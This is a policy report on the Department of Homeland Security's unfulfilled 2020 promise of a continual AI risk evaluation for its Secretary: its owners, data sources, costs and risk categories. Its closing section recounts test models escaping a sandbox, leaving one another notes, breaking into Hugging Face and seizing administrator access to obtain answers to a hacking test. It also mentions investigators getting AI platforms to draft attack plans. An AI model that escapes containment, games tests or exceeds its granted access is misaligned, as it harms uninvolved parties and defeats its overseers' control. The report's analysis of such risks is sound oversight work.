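# Continual evaluation of AI risks in a government department: how a standing process for reporting to its leaders works

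## What the Department of Homeland Security set out to do in 2020

Continual evaluation of AI risks means repeatedly reassessing the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to a country and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. In December 2020 the United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cabinet department that deals with terrorism, border control, disasters and infrastructure protection, promised to set up such a process. It would draw on the knowledge of DHS staff, companies and academics to produce a report for the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads the department. The promise takes up one paragraph, headed Objective 3.1, in the *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020).

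### The department and the homeland

Congress created DHS after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2002 President George W. Bush's White House proposed a single department to replace a "confusing patchwork of government activities" (reprinted by Salem Press). The Homeland Security Act became law that November, and the department opened on 1 March 2003. It took in 22 existing federal offices. They kept working as separate entities under shared rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Homeland Security Act 2002*. In a department assembled this way, knowledge about a new danger does not naturally collect in one place.

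The mission Congress gave DHS in *6 USC 111* starts with preventing terrorist attacks within the United States, making the country less vulnerable to them, and limiting the damage from those that happen. The law also makes DHS a focal point for natural and manmade crises, so its mission covers a fault in AI software that blacks out a city, even when there is no attacker.

DHS calls the agencies inside it components. The two largest, both of which travellers meet, are Customs and Border Protection, which guards the borders and ports of entry, and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers. In September 2022 they had 63,621 and 61,555 civilian staff respectively (Painter, 2023, *The Department of Homeland Security*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement investigates breaches of customs, trade and immigration law, and Citizenship and Immigration Services handles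 applications. The Coast Guard, a military service, looks after ports and waterways. The Secret Service protects the President and investigates counterfeiting, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs disaster relief.

The components whose work is closest to AI risks were much smaller. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles cyber defence and critical infrastructure, had 2,671 civilian employees. The Science and Technology Directorate, the research arm, had 486, and the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had 249. Together they had roughly one employee for every nineteen at Customs and Border Protection.

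The Act defines "the homeland" as the United States, and the definitions in the U.S. Code extend that to waters within US jurisdiction. "Homeland security" has no such settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Homeland Security* (2013) found that, ten years after the 2001 attacks, the government still had no single definition of it, and that different strategies included different missions. A report on risks to the homeland therefore covers a fixed territory but has no fixed list of hazards. An AI-assisted break-in at a water utility in Ohio would count as such a risk wherever the intruder was, while the same break-in at a utility in Poland would count only as a warning.

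### Objective 3.1, clause by clause

The 2020 strategy has five goals: assessing AI's impact, investing in AI, mitigating its risks, building a workforce and winning public trust. The continual evaluation of AI risks is Objective 3.1, the first under the third goal. The document shows signs of haste. DHS issued it on the same day as the executive order it builds on, and one page gives that order the wrong number. The table of contents leaves out the continual evaluation of AI risks and assigns the number 3.1 to guidance on the use of data. That may be a mistake, or the objective may have been added late.

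DHS argues that fast-moving AI research and the rapid growth of computing power, on both classical and quantum machines, together demand "a constant and continual evaluation of AI risks". Assessments of AI go out of date as the technology changes and have to be redone, but that reasoning does not establish how often. Objective 3.1 promises "a report", in the singular, whereas elsewhere in the strategy DHS wrote "annually" when it wanted something every year. A Secretary could have read the objective as a promise of one report or of a series. A series is the better reading because the heading refers to a process for continual evaluation.

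Objective 3.1 names the department itself, the private sector and academia as sources of expertise. Other parts of the strategy would have contributed to the department's own expertise. DHS planned a survey to find employees who already knew about AI, and an exchange programme whose fellows would rotate between DHS and companies or universities and report back on the state of research. The objective does not list other federal agencies or foreign governments, although DHS included both among the partners for its first goal. DHS has its own intelligence office, and the Coast Guard belongs to the US intelligence community, which partly makes up for the omission. Still, a process that strictly followed the wording of Objective 3.1 would have had no formal place for, say, the Department of Energy's weapons scientists.

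The report is written for the Secretary, who sits in the cabinet and on the National Security Council and can direct the department's components. DHS did not commit to sharing it with Congress or the public, so its writers can use classified material, but outsiders may never learn whether it exists. A separate objective commits DHS to telling the public about AI risks, but only "when practical" and with allowances for intelligence, law enforcement and the military.

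Finally, the report was to cover "the current state and projected future risks of AI to the homeland". The phrase is ambiguous. If "current state" means the state of AI, the report would open with a survey of the technology and rate only future dangers. If it means the state of the risks, the report would have to rate present dangers as well. The second reading fits the heading better and is more useful to a Secretary, who has to decide on this year's budget before planning for 2030.

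DHS did not name an office to write the report or set a deadline for it. It left roles, responsibilities and timelines for the whole strategy to a separate implementation plan, which was to follow.

### Risk, now and later

The strategy did not define risk, but the department already had a definition in its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), which it published so that its components would use the same words in the same sense. The lexicon defines risk as the "potential for an unwanted outcome", and its size depends on both how likely an event is and what the event would do. For example, if a basement near a river floods about once in fifty years and each flood costs $20,000, the risk averages about $400 a year.

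With deliberate harm, likelihood has two parts. One is threat, which concerns the people who might attack and what they are able to do. The other is vulnerability, which FEMA, in its training material, describes as a feature that leaves something open to exploitation. The lexicon includes a worked example. Guards fail to stop an attack one time in ten, and security equipment fails three times in ten. If the two failures are independent, an attack that somebody attempts will succeed with probability

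0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03,

or 3 percent. That figure measures vulnerability alone, because it leaves open whether anyone will try. It also leans heavily on the word "independent". Suppose a new AI tool helps attackers fool the guards and the equipment at the same moment. The chance of success could then climb as high as 10 percent, although each defence, tested separately, would fail exactly as often as before.

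Current risk is the risk from AI systems and adversaries as they are today. The lexicon calls the general idea baseline risk, meaning the present level of risk with existing protections counted in. For the householder, that is the risk of flooding with the pump already in the basement. Analysts sometimes prefer to start from an imaginary world with no protections, which works well enough for floods because a river doesn't react to protections. The lexicon describes this as a poor approximation for terrorism and crime, since real adversaries would change their behaviour if the protections vanished. The same caution applies to people who misuse AI, because they adapt too.

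A projected risk is a risk expected by a stated future date, with a stated probability. "There is a 30 percent chance that the basement floods before 2035" is a projection, because in 2035 anyone can check whether it flooded, and a forecaster who makes many such statements builds up a record. "The river is getting worse" is not a projection, because it gives no date or probability. The lexicon has no entry for projected risk. Its nearest term is alternative futures analysis, a family of techniques for exploring several possible futures by varying the main trends. The family includes forecasts, but also scenarios without probabilities, which are good for testing whether a plan would still work but give a Secretary little help in deciding which of two dangers to spend money on.

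A standing process is work that repeats on a schedule and has a named owner. A boiler service that one member of a household books every October is a standing process, whereas a survey done before buying the house is a single study, however thorough. Objective 3.1 describes the purpose of a standing process but gives neither a schedule nor an owner.

### Work that resembles the promised report

In the same strategy, DHS also committed to three other pieces of work that are easy to mistake for the report on AI risks.

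| Work | Subject | Who does it | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report under Objective 3.1 | Current and projected risks of AI to the homeland | DHS staff, companies and academics; no lead office | The Secretary | No interval given |
| Report on implementation | Progress in carrying out the strategy | Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans | The Secretary | Yearly |
| Checks on DHS's own AI | Bias and other unintended results | The component that runs the system | No reader given | Continually |
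| Picture of adversaries' AI (Objective 3.9) | Adversaries' AI capabilities and the risks from them | No lead office | The Secretary | Continuously updated |

The implementation report goes to the same reader as the risk report, but unlike the risk report it has a clear author and a fixed schedule. It covers the department's own performance: successes, obstacles, and changes the strategy might need. An official could write a good implementation report, recording for example that work on Objective 3.1 was on track, without mentioning any danger to the country.

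The checks on DHS's own systems cause confusion because DHS mentioned them in the same paragraph as the promised report, one sentence earlier. If face-matching software at an airport makes more mistakes with some travellers than with others, the component that runs it has to find and correct the fault. This is quality control, and the fault bears on risks to the homeland only when it weakens the country's defences, for instance by letting through someone whom officers should have stopped.

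Objective 3.9 overlaps with Objective 3.1. Under Objective 3.9, DHS undertook to keep a "broad and evolving picture" of adversaries' AI, to inform the Secretary and to counter malicious activity. If a foreign government uses AI to break into American networks, the incident belongs both in that picture and in the report under Objective 3.1. An accidental shutdown of part of the grid by an electricity company's own AI software belongs only in the report, since nobody meant any harm. It would be sensible to treat the picture of adversaries as one input to the wider report, but DHS didn't spell out any link between the two.

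### From 2020 to 2026

The rules around the promise changed three times in the next six years. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which required federal agencies to send the Secretary of Homeland Security a yearly assessment of AI risks in critical infrastructure. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked it in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), ending that requirement. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which gives CISA new tasks in cyber defence and in a voluntary arrangement for examining the most capable AI models before release.

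No known public record shows that DHS ever delivered the report promised in Objective 3.1. Several documents come close, but none is that report. DHS's *S&T Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Strategic Plan* grew out of the 2020 strategy, but it sets goals for the Science and Technology Directorate's research. DHS's public threat outlook for 2024, as Security Magazine summarised it, lists foreign governments' use of AI to improve the translations in their influence campaigns alongside drugs, migration and espionage.

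A closer match is a 24-page report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished it in late April 2024, and DHS made it public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. It was a single study of one group of threats, required by Biden's 2023 order and addressed to the President.

The yearly infrastructure assessments came closest in form, because they were meant to recur and they went to the Secretary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined sixteen sector assessments and one subsector assessment. It found gaps in the guidance that DHS had given the agencies, and DHS agreed to add advice on how to identify risks and judge their level. Even without those gaps, the assessments would have covered only part of Objective 3.1, because they dealt with AI in use within infrastructure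 sectors and Biden's order did not require projections to a future date.

Probably nobody wrote the promised report, though a Secretary may have received it and kept it secret. Secrecy is less likely because DHS published the 2024 report on weapons of mass destruction, a subject at least as sensitive, within about two months. DHS had left the assignment of work to the implementation plan, and Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the department's inspector general found no such plan existed. DHS had also said that it would consider in 2024 whether the strategy needed updating, but its AI Task Force had still not finished the update by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

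## The office that runs the process and its sources inside the department

On 30 January 2025 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, released an audit of how DHS governs its own AI. The department's use of AI had grown between 2022 and 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The auditors credited DHS for new guidance, a chief AI officer and a task force. They blamed its failure to carry out its 2020 strategy on the lack of an implementation plan, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. They also blamed a shortage of resources. DHS accepted all 20 of their recommendations, according to Nextgov.

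The audit dealt with DHS's own systems, but the same gap left the AI risk report promised in Objective 3.1 without an author.

### How an objective without a plan comes to nothing

An objective in a strategy becomes work when an official assigns it to a particular office. At least five parts of DHS could reasonably have written the AI risk report, and each could have assumed that another would. Since no office had the job, none had a reason to request staff for it, and because a department's budget request starts from what its offices ask for, the report had no money. It also had no deadline, so congressional aides had no missed date to ask about. An objective without a deadline can stay in a published strategy for years while everyone involved is technically doing their job.

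It took more than four years for the audit to expose the gap, and the inspector general's office, which found it, may soon have less capacity to look for others. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would remove 85 full-time posts from its staff, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*, and the budget documents acknowledge that this would affect its oversight of the department.

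DHS accepted the 20 recommendations but may not act on them, because its record of carrying out recommendations is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO, the congressional auditor, made eight recommendations about a CISA tool and DHS's list of its AI systems, and DHS had carried out all eight by January 2025. But in March 2017 the inspector general recommended that the department's intelligence office formalise how its field staff work with other components, and that recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025).

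### Four candidates

The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans (the policy office) coordinates policy across DHS. An AI risk report would have to cover everything from ports to disaster relief, all of which this office already deals with. It runs no large programme whose budget would rise or fall with the findings. But it collects little evidence of its own, so it would depend on the components for data and on intelligence staff for secret material. It works close to the Secretary's agenda, which gives its writers a reason to soften a finding that contradicts an announced policy. The auditors also found that DHS could not report adequately on its progress without a plan, and reporting on that progress was already this office's job.

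On paper, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) looks like the natural author. It belongs to the US intelligence community, its analysts have access to classified reporting, and it already writes threat assessments, including the public Homeland Threat Assessment. Its head also leads the DHS Intelligence Enterprise, which consists of I&A and the intelligence offices of nine components.

I&A has a poor record with yearly work, however. Each year since 2013, DHS policy has required it to propose a combined budget for the network, rank the intelligence priorities, and send the Secretary an evaluation of the components' intelligence programmes. The Secretary is meant to receive the results of at least two of these duties, as with the AI risk report. Yet the first combined budget I&A gave the Secretary was for fiscal year 2025, and it first reported the results of its programme reviews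 in fiscal year 2024. GAO blamed a lack of leadership focus. As of June 2025, I&A still had no procedures to make sure the work was repeated each year, though its officials expected to finish guidance on the budget and the priorities by December 2026. So giving Objective 3.1 the owner and schedule it lacked would not have guaranteed a report.

I&A is also shrinking. It had about 1,000 people in early 2025. That summer DHS leaders planned to cut it to 275 but paused the plan after police associations and Jewish organisations objected. By November gradual departures had reduced its staff to about 500, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Congress weighed measure to curtail scope of DHS intelligence office* (2025). The House Intelligence Committee meanwhile considered barring the office from gathering and analysing intelligence. The budget proposal for 2027 would fold it into DHS headquarters, and Government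 Executive (2026) expected this to raise questions in Congress about the office's independence. An administration official told Defense One (2026) that it would remain in the intelligence community.

An office under this much pressure has a reason to find large threats, which justify its staff. Its analysts also study adversaries, so they would probably give accidents little space in their reports.

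CISA knows the most about AI-assisted attacks on computer networks. Under *Executive Order 14409* it also has a role in the voluntary examination of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It knows much less about biological weapons, forged documents or terrorist recruitment, so a report written there would lean towards cyber risk. CISA also has an incentive to rate cyber risk highly, because a high rating supports its budget. But it relies on companies to share information, and a blunt passage about a software maker could lead that company to stop cooperating.

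The Science and Technology Directorate can judge technical claims, and its head co-chaired the department's AI task force from the task force's creation in 2023, but the directorate mainly funds and manages research. GAO does not list it among the components in the intelligence network, so its scientists would need a special arrangement to see threat reporting regularly. If the directorate found that a danger needed more study, it would also be making a case for more money for itself.

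### The chief AI officer

The remaining candidate is the chief AI officer, who is responsible for the department's own use of AI. DHS (2023) announced its first chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, who was already its chief information officer. He also co-chaired the AI task force, which the Secretary had told to advance the use of AI in DHS's missions.

The case against giving this officer the risk report became stronger in September 2026, when DHS revised Directive 139-08, its internal rules for developing, buying and using AI. MeriTalk reported that the chief AI officer may now waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy", including prohibitions such as those on relying solely on AI output to arrest someone or deny a government benefit, and on improper large-scale surveillance. To grant a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances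 and document the technical and operational reasons. The officer cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and without an end date. His concern was people's rights, but the same power also creates a problem for risk reporting. Suppose the officer waives a testing rule so that a component can start using a document-checking model at the border, and smugglers then learn how to fool it. An honest report would list the model as a weakness in the country's defences. If the officer wrote that report, they would be rating a danger their own waiver had helped create. Even an officer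 acting in good faith would already have formed an opinion about the risk while documenting why the exception was acceptable.

The conflict would affect only the parts of the report where DHS's own AI is part of the defence, as in passenger screening or detecting network intrusions. A foreign group's use of AI to write malicious software, for example, has nothing to do with a DHS waiver. There is also a more general worry that an official whose job is to get AI into use will tend to see its risks as manageable.

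In the officer's favour, few people at DHS know as much about AI as the officer does or can see as much of the department's use of it. The officer can approve AI uses and order components to retire those that break the rules, and the directive also covers AI in intelligence work and national security systems. The post has also dealt with outside threats. According to HSToday, Hysen told senators in June 2023 that adversaries' use of AI was a real risk and that the task force was looking into it. Excluding these specialists would make the report worse.

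That is a good argument for involving the officer, but it doesn't require the officer to be in charge. The officer's specialists could draft the technical passages, and the officer could add written comments for the Secretary, while another office decided the ratings. The policy office, with analysts on loan from I&A and CISA, seems the best place for that job because it has the widest view and the smallest stake in any one finding. I&A already has the analysts and the access, so it would be the better choice if its staffing settled and it built a record of finishing yearly work.

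### A British arrangement

The United Kingdom gave a similar job to a technology ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses its central AI risk function. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the government described a multidisciplinary team there that would monitor AI risks across the economy. It also planned to consult on an AI risk register, a maintained list of risks with the rating, evidence and owner of each. Sector regulators, such as those for medicines or finance, hold much of the evidence, so the central team's task is largely to collect and compare it.

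The British arrangement gives AI risk a named team with a wide remit, which DHS never did. The team can compare the risks of unfair lending software with those of a cyberattack, which would fall outside a homeland security department's job. But its ministry is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow, so it has a different form of the conflict of interest that DHS's chief AI officer faces. A technology ministry also has less direct access to secret intelligence than I&A does. DHS could copy the named team and the register without moving the work out of the department.

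### Evidence from inside the department

Whichever office writes the report will depend on records that other people keep for other purposes. Incident reports from the components are the least processed. Border officers record forged documents, airport screeners record prohibited items, and the Coast Guard records accidents in ports. These reports arrive daily, and a small team could total them each month. But an officer who finds a forged passport may not be able to tell whether software generated the photograph. If the form does not ask about AI, a search for AI cases will find almost none, and a reader could wrongly conclude that such cases are rare. Adding a question to the form would help, although the count would then jump in the first year because officers had started answering it.

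Counting AI cases is also of little use without a long record of ordinary attacks, because nobody can otherwise tell whether attackers with AI succeed more often than attackers without it. DHS used to fund a University of Maryland database of terrorism and targeted violence in the United States. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), in a report critical of the administration, called on DHS to restore the funding.

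**Intelligence.** The components' intelligence offices turn raw reports into finished assessments, such as those Customs and Border Protection's office writes for border operations. The offices produce these throughout the year but take their direction from a yearly ranking. For fiscal year 2025, I&A sent the components a template for ranking topics by priority. An AI risk team would want AI misuse on that template, since topics ranked near the top get more attention. The Secret Service, which investigates financial fraud, is not among the nine components on GAO's list, so reports of criminals using AI to imitate a relative's voice would need a separate route.

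Intelligence sometimes fails because it is not shared in time. I&A spotted online threats before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 but did not share them soon enough to be useful, according to a 2022 oversight report cited by Defense One (2026). Intelligence can also be wrong. GAO found that I&A had no process for identifying experts in the components who could check its products, and analysts said this had caused errors. I&A completed a list of such experts in June 2025. For AI, the list would need people who have tested models themselves, because a false claim about what a model can do may sound plausible to an intelligence analyst.

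**Fusion centers** are state-owned offices, about eighty across the country, where federal, state, local and tribal officials share information. They can pass on a local case, such as a threat against a school made with a cloned voice, long before it appears in any national count. Their reporting is continuous but uneven, because each center follows its own state's priorities and DHS cannot order it to collect anything. It depends heavily on the I&A staff who work inside the centers. Four law enforcement associations called these staff and I&A's products "vital tools" in a July 2025 letter reported by Good Morning America, and the National Sheriffs' Association made a similar case to Congress, according to CBS News. Government Executive (2025) reported that the plan to cut I&A to 275 people would have assigned about 80 of them to the centers. That is roughly one person per center, with no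 cover for holidays or illness.

Outside partners send CISA technical details of cyberattacks in a fixed format. Software checks each submission for personal information, people review the results, and CISA passes the threat details on to other defenders. Following GAO's recommendations, CISA began using a dashboard to monitor each month how often the software raises false alarms and how long each item takes to go out. In 2022, Congress also told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

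CISA's data are therefore the most frequent and measurable of the internal sources, but they record what an attacker did without showing how the attacker worked. A burst of login attempts looks much the same whether it comes from a simple script or an AI agent. The data can show that attacks are becoming faster or more common, but an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether AI is the reason.

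### The AI use-case inventory

DHS has published a yearly list of the ways it uses AI since 2022, as *Executive Order 13960* of December 2020 requires of federal agencies. The list leaves out classified and sensitive uses, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). The risk team can use it to see which of the country's defences depend on AI. For example, if researchers found a way to fool a certain kind of face-matching software, the team could look up which checkpoints use it.

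That works only if the entries are right. GAO found in 2024 that DHS did not check whether the systems on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not. In October 2024 DHS made an inventory manager in each component responsible for accuracy. The inspector general's audit, released three months later, still found no formal process for reviewing and verifying the data, Seldon reported in *OIG*. The auditors also found 13 uses that DHS had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update.

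The July 2026 update had similar problems. It came out about three months after the 3 April deadline set by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The changes mostly concerned "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Components must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them for harm. The entries below come from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

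| Entry | Component | Change in July 2026 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Customs and Border Protection | No longer high-impact | No reason given; the component erased its earlier risk management details |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Moved back to a pilot | In operation since September 2025; the component removed its risk management details |
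| Real-Time Language Translation Services | Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Moved to deployed | In use since June 2025, about a year before the list showed it |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in water | Coast Guard | Retired | The earlier list called it a pilot, though it had been in operation since September 2024 |
| AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer queries | Transportation Security Administration | Deleted | No reason given |

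Some changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool's classification to high-impact and described how it manages the risks, and DHS explained in writing why it had lowered a visa database's classification.

The unexplained changes would mislead anyone who used the inventory to follow a trend. Suppose the risk team counted fewer high-impact systems with unfinished safeguards in July than in January. The components might have finished the safeguards, or they might have reclassified the systems and emptied the fields. The team could not tell which from the latest version alone. It could guard against this with little effort by keeping a dated copy of every version and asking for a written reason for each change. The same rule would suit the risk register, where people will be at least as tempted to lower a rating quietly.

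### A promise in a strategy and a duty in law

A new Secretary can drop a department's strategy. A presidential order has more force, but the next president can revoke it immediately, which is how the yearly assessments of AI in critical infrastructure lost their legal basis in 2025. A statute lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it.

The closest thing to a statutory version of Objective 3.1 is H.R. 1736, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). The bill would require the Secretary, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to deliver an assessment within a year of enactment and then annually for five more years. Each assessment would recommend countermeasures and analyse the previous calendar year's cases in which foreign terrorist organisations or individuals used, or tried to use, generative AI to spread extremist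 messages and recruit, or to develop or deploy weapons of mass destruction. DHS would publish the unclassified part and brief six congressional committees within 30 days. It would also have to review what the fusion centers had gathered on the subject and share its own information with them.

The bill is much narrower than Objective 3.1. It leaves out accidents, hacking by foreign governments and all non-generative AI. The required analysis covers the previous year, so DHS could comply without making any projections. The bill assigns the duty to "the Secretary" without specifying which office would do the work.

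A legal duty is no guarantee either. Statute and DHS policy both require I&A to produce a combined budget proposal, yet it went years without producing one. That proposal was due only to the Secretary, however, so few people outside the department would have noticed it was missing. If DHS owed an assessment to six committees and had to put it on its website, people would notice at once if it didn't appear. But officials may hesitate to describe a weakness in their own department in a document that Congress will read, even with a classified annex available. The Secretary would probably get franker advice from a private report, with the published assessment as a shorter version of it.

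The bill has wide support but has not become law. The committee approved it 21 to 0 in September 2025, and the House passed it by voice vote on 19 November, according to LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025). It then went to the Senate's homeland security committee. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a very similar bill, S. 4762, on 11 June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). That bill went to the same committee, and LegiScan's *US SB4762* (2026) lists no later action.

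The two bills will lapse if they have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to start again. They may find more interest. The committee's incoming chair is preparing hearings on AI, after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to draft plans for a terrorist attack in the United States, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The House bill's sponsor, August Pfluger, also asked GAO in March 2026 for a one-time study of violent extremists' use of AI. GAO agreed but was waiting for staff to become free, MeriTalk reported.

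### Staff and cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that H.R. 1736 would cost less than $500,000 from 2026 to 2030, mostly for the reports (*H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, 2025). CBO (2024) put the cost of one employee at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, at $270,000 for 2025. At that rate, H.R. 1736 would pay for less than two years of one person's work, spread over five years. This may be enough to summarise incidents that DHS already knows about, but it would not pay for testing claims about what an AI model can do or estimating the probability of an attack in 2030.

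Objective 3.1 would need more staff. DHS has published no figure, so the following is a rough estimate of a team that could cover every kind of AI risk and keep a register up to date.

| Role | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the team | 1 | Decides disputed ratings and briefs the Secretary |
| Intelligence analysts | 2 | Foreign governments, terrorists and criminals |
| Cyber analyst | 1 | CISA's data and attacks on infrastructure |
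| Biological and chemical specialist | 1 | Weapons risks |
| AI engineers | 2 | Checking claims about what models can do |
| Statistician | 1 | Probabilities, and scoring of past forecasts |
| Register manager | 1 | Collecting data from components and recording every change |

Each of the nine component intelligence offices would also need a named contact for perhaps half a day a week, or almost one more full-time person in total. Ten people at $270,000 each would cost $2.7 million a year. That is at least 27 times the yearly average in CBO's estimate for H.R. 1736, but only a little over $2 in every $100,000 of the $118.4 billion that the White House proposed for DHS in 2027.

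The AI engineers would be the hardest to find, and $270,000 may be too low for them, since AI companies recruit the same people. They would also need security clearances, which can take many months. Borrowing cleared engineers from CISA or the Science and Technology Directorate would be quicker, as long as their home offices did not keep calling them back for urgent work.

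## Which risks to track

Ten people cannot study every way AI might harm the country, so somebody has to decide which risks go on the register. DHS already sorts AI risks in the safety guidelines it issued on 29 April 2024 for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidelines divide them into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. CISA led the work, according to DHS (2024). GAO recounts that CISA had offered other agencies an early version in December 2023, for the first yearly infrastructure assessments. DHS kept the same categories in its voluntary framework of November 2024, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarised.

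### The three categories

An attack using AI is a physical attack or cyberattack that people use AI to plan, automate or enlarge. For example, a caller could use AI to imitate the voice of a water plant's manager and persuade the night-shift operator to give away a password. Criminals made calls like this before AI, but they needed a good mimic. With AI, one person could make hundreds in an evening.

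An attack on an AI system targets AI that the country's infrastructure relies on. The attacker may tamper with a model's data, extract the model, interrupt its service or show it something it will misread, according to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*. Some of these attacks don't require a computer. For example, a smuggler could disguise a prohibited item so that an airport's baggage-scanning software classifies it as harmless.

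An AI system can fail without being attacked. For example, a dam operator might rely on software that predicts how much water will arrive but has learned only from ordinary years. In an unprecedented storm, the prediction could be far too low, and the operator would open the gates too late. Engineers call a system brittle when it works in familiar conditions but fails in new ones. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists brittleness among the common failures.

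The team can sort most cases by asking whether anyone meant harm and, if so, whether AI was the tool or the target. This helps because the remedies differ. The water utility needs a rule about passwords, the airport needs scanning software that is harder to fool, and the dam operator needs better testing and an engineer who checks the forecast.

However, DHS wrote the scheme for infrastructure, and a register for the whole homeland has to cover other risks too. For example, a terrorist who used AI to help make a biological weapon and released it in a crowd would not be attacking infrastructure. DHS addressed that danger in a separate report on weapons of mass destruction, announced on the same day as the guidelines.

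### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others, first described the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. It had found an AI agent (software that pursues a goal through many steps on its own) moving through its internal systems over a weekend and collecting credentials. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

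Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. It had been testing the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. But the sandbox was connected to an internal store of software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the store's software, used it to reach the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went to get them.

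Hugging Face also concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test, based on about 17,600 of the agent's actions that it recovered between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. But OpenAI found in its later technical report that the agents had copied four private code repositories, and had gone from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

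There were warning signs before the break-in. In May, agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in the software store, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After agents seized control of the store, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In November, California alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to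 YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

### Which category holds it

On 16 July a risk team would have filed the break-in at Hugging Face under attacks using AI. The company's engineers saw what looked like a skilled and tireless intruder, and they had to defend against it as one. But that category assumes that somebody is using AI against the victim, and OpenAI had instructed its models to attack only the targets in the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

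Some experts think that describing AI as acting on its own understates OpenAI's responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that the models followed their instructions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He has a point about responsibility, but carelessly removing safeguards doesn't turn the resulting accident into an attack.

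The case also fits poorly under attacks on AI systems. The victim was an AI company, but the agents were trying to get test answers, not to damage or steal the models the company hosts.

That leaves failures, which fit best. CISA's definition of a failure includes "unintended behavior", and Reed gives autonomy as a common form. CISA's 2026 guidance on AI agents similarly asks developers to limit the damage that unexpected behaviour can do, according to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The fit is still awkward, because the models did not break down like the dam software. They were alarmingly good at what they were doing, and the victim was not the company using them. An electricity company that searched for failures only in its own AI would miss this kind of risk.

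For now, AI that does serious harm nobody asked for is better filed under failures than given a fourth category. Infrastructure agencies already use the three categories, and a new one would make their assessments harder to compare with the register. The risk should have its own entry, linked to the one on criminals who break into networks with AI, so that CISA's defenders see both. There is still a case for a separate category. Ordinary failures should become rarer as models improve, whereas an agent that goes after the wrong target becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The evidence on such agents also comes from different places than the evidence on ordinary failures, mainly the developers' own tests. If several such entries build up, the category should be added.

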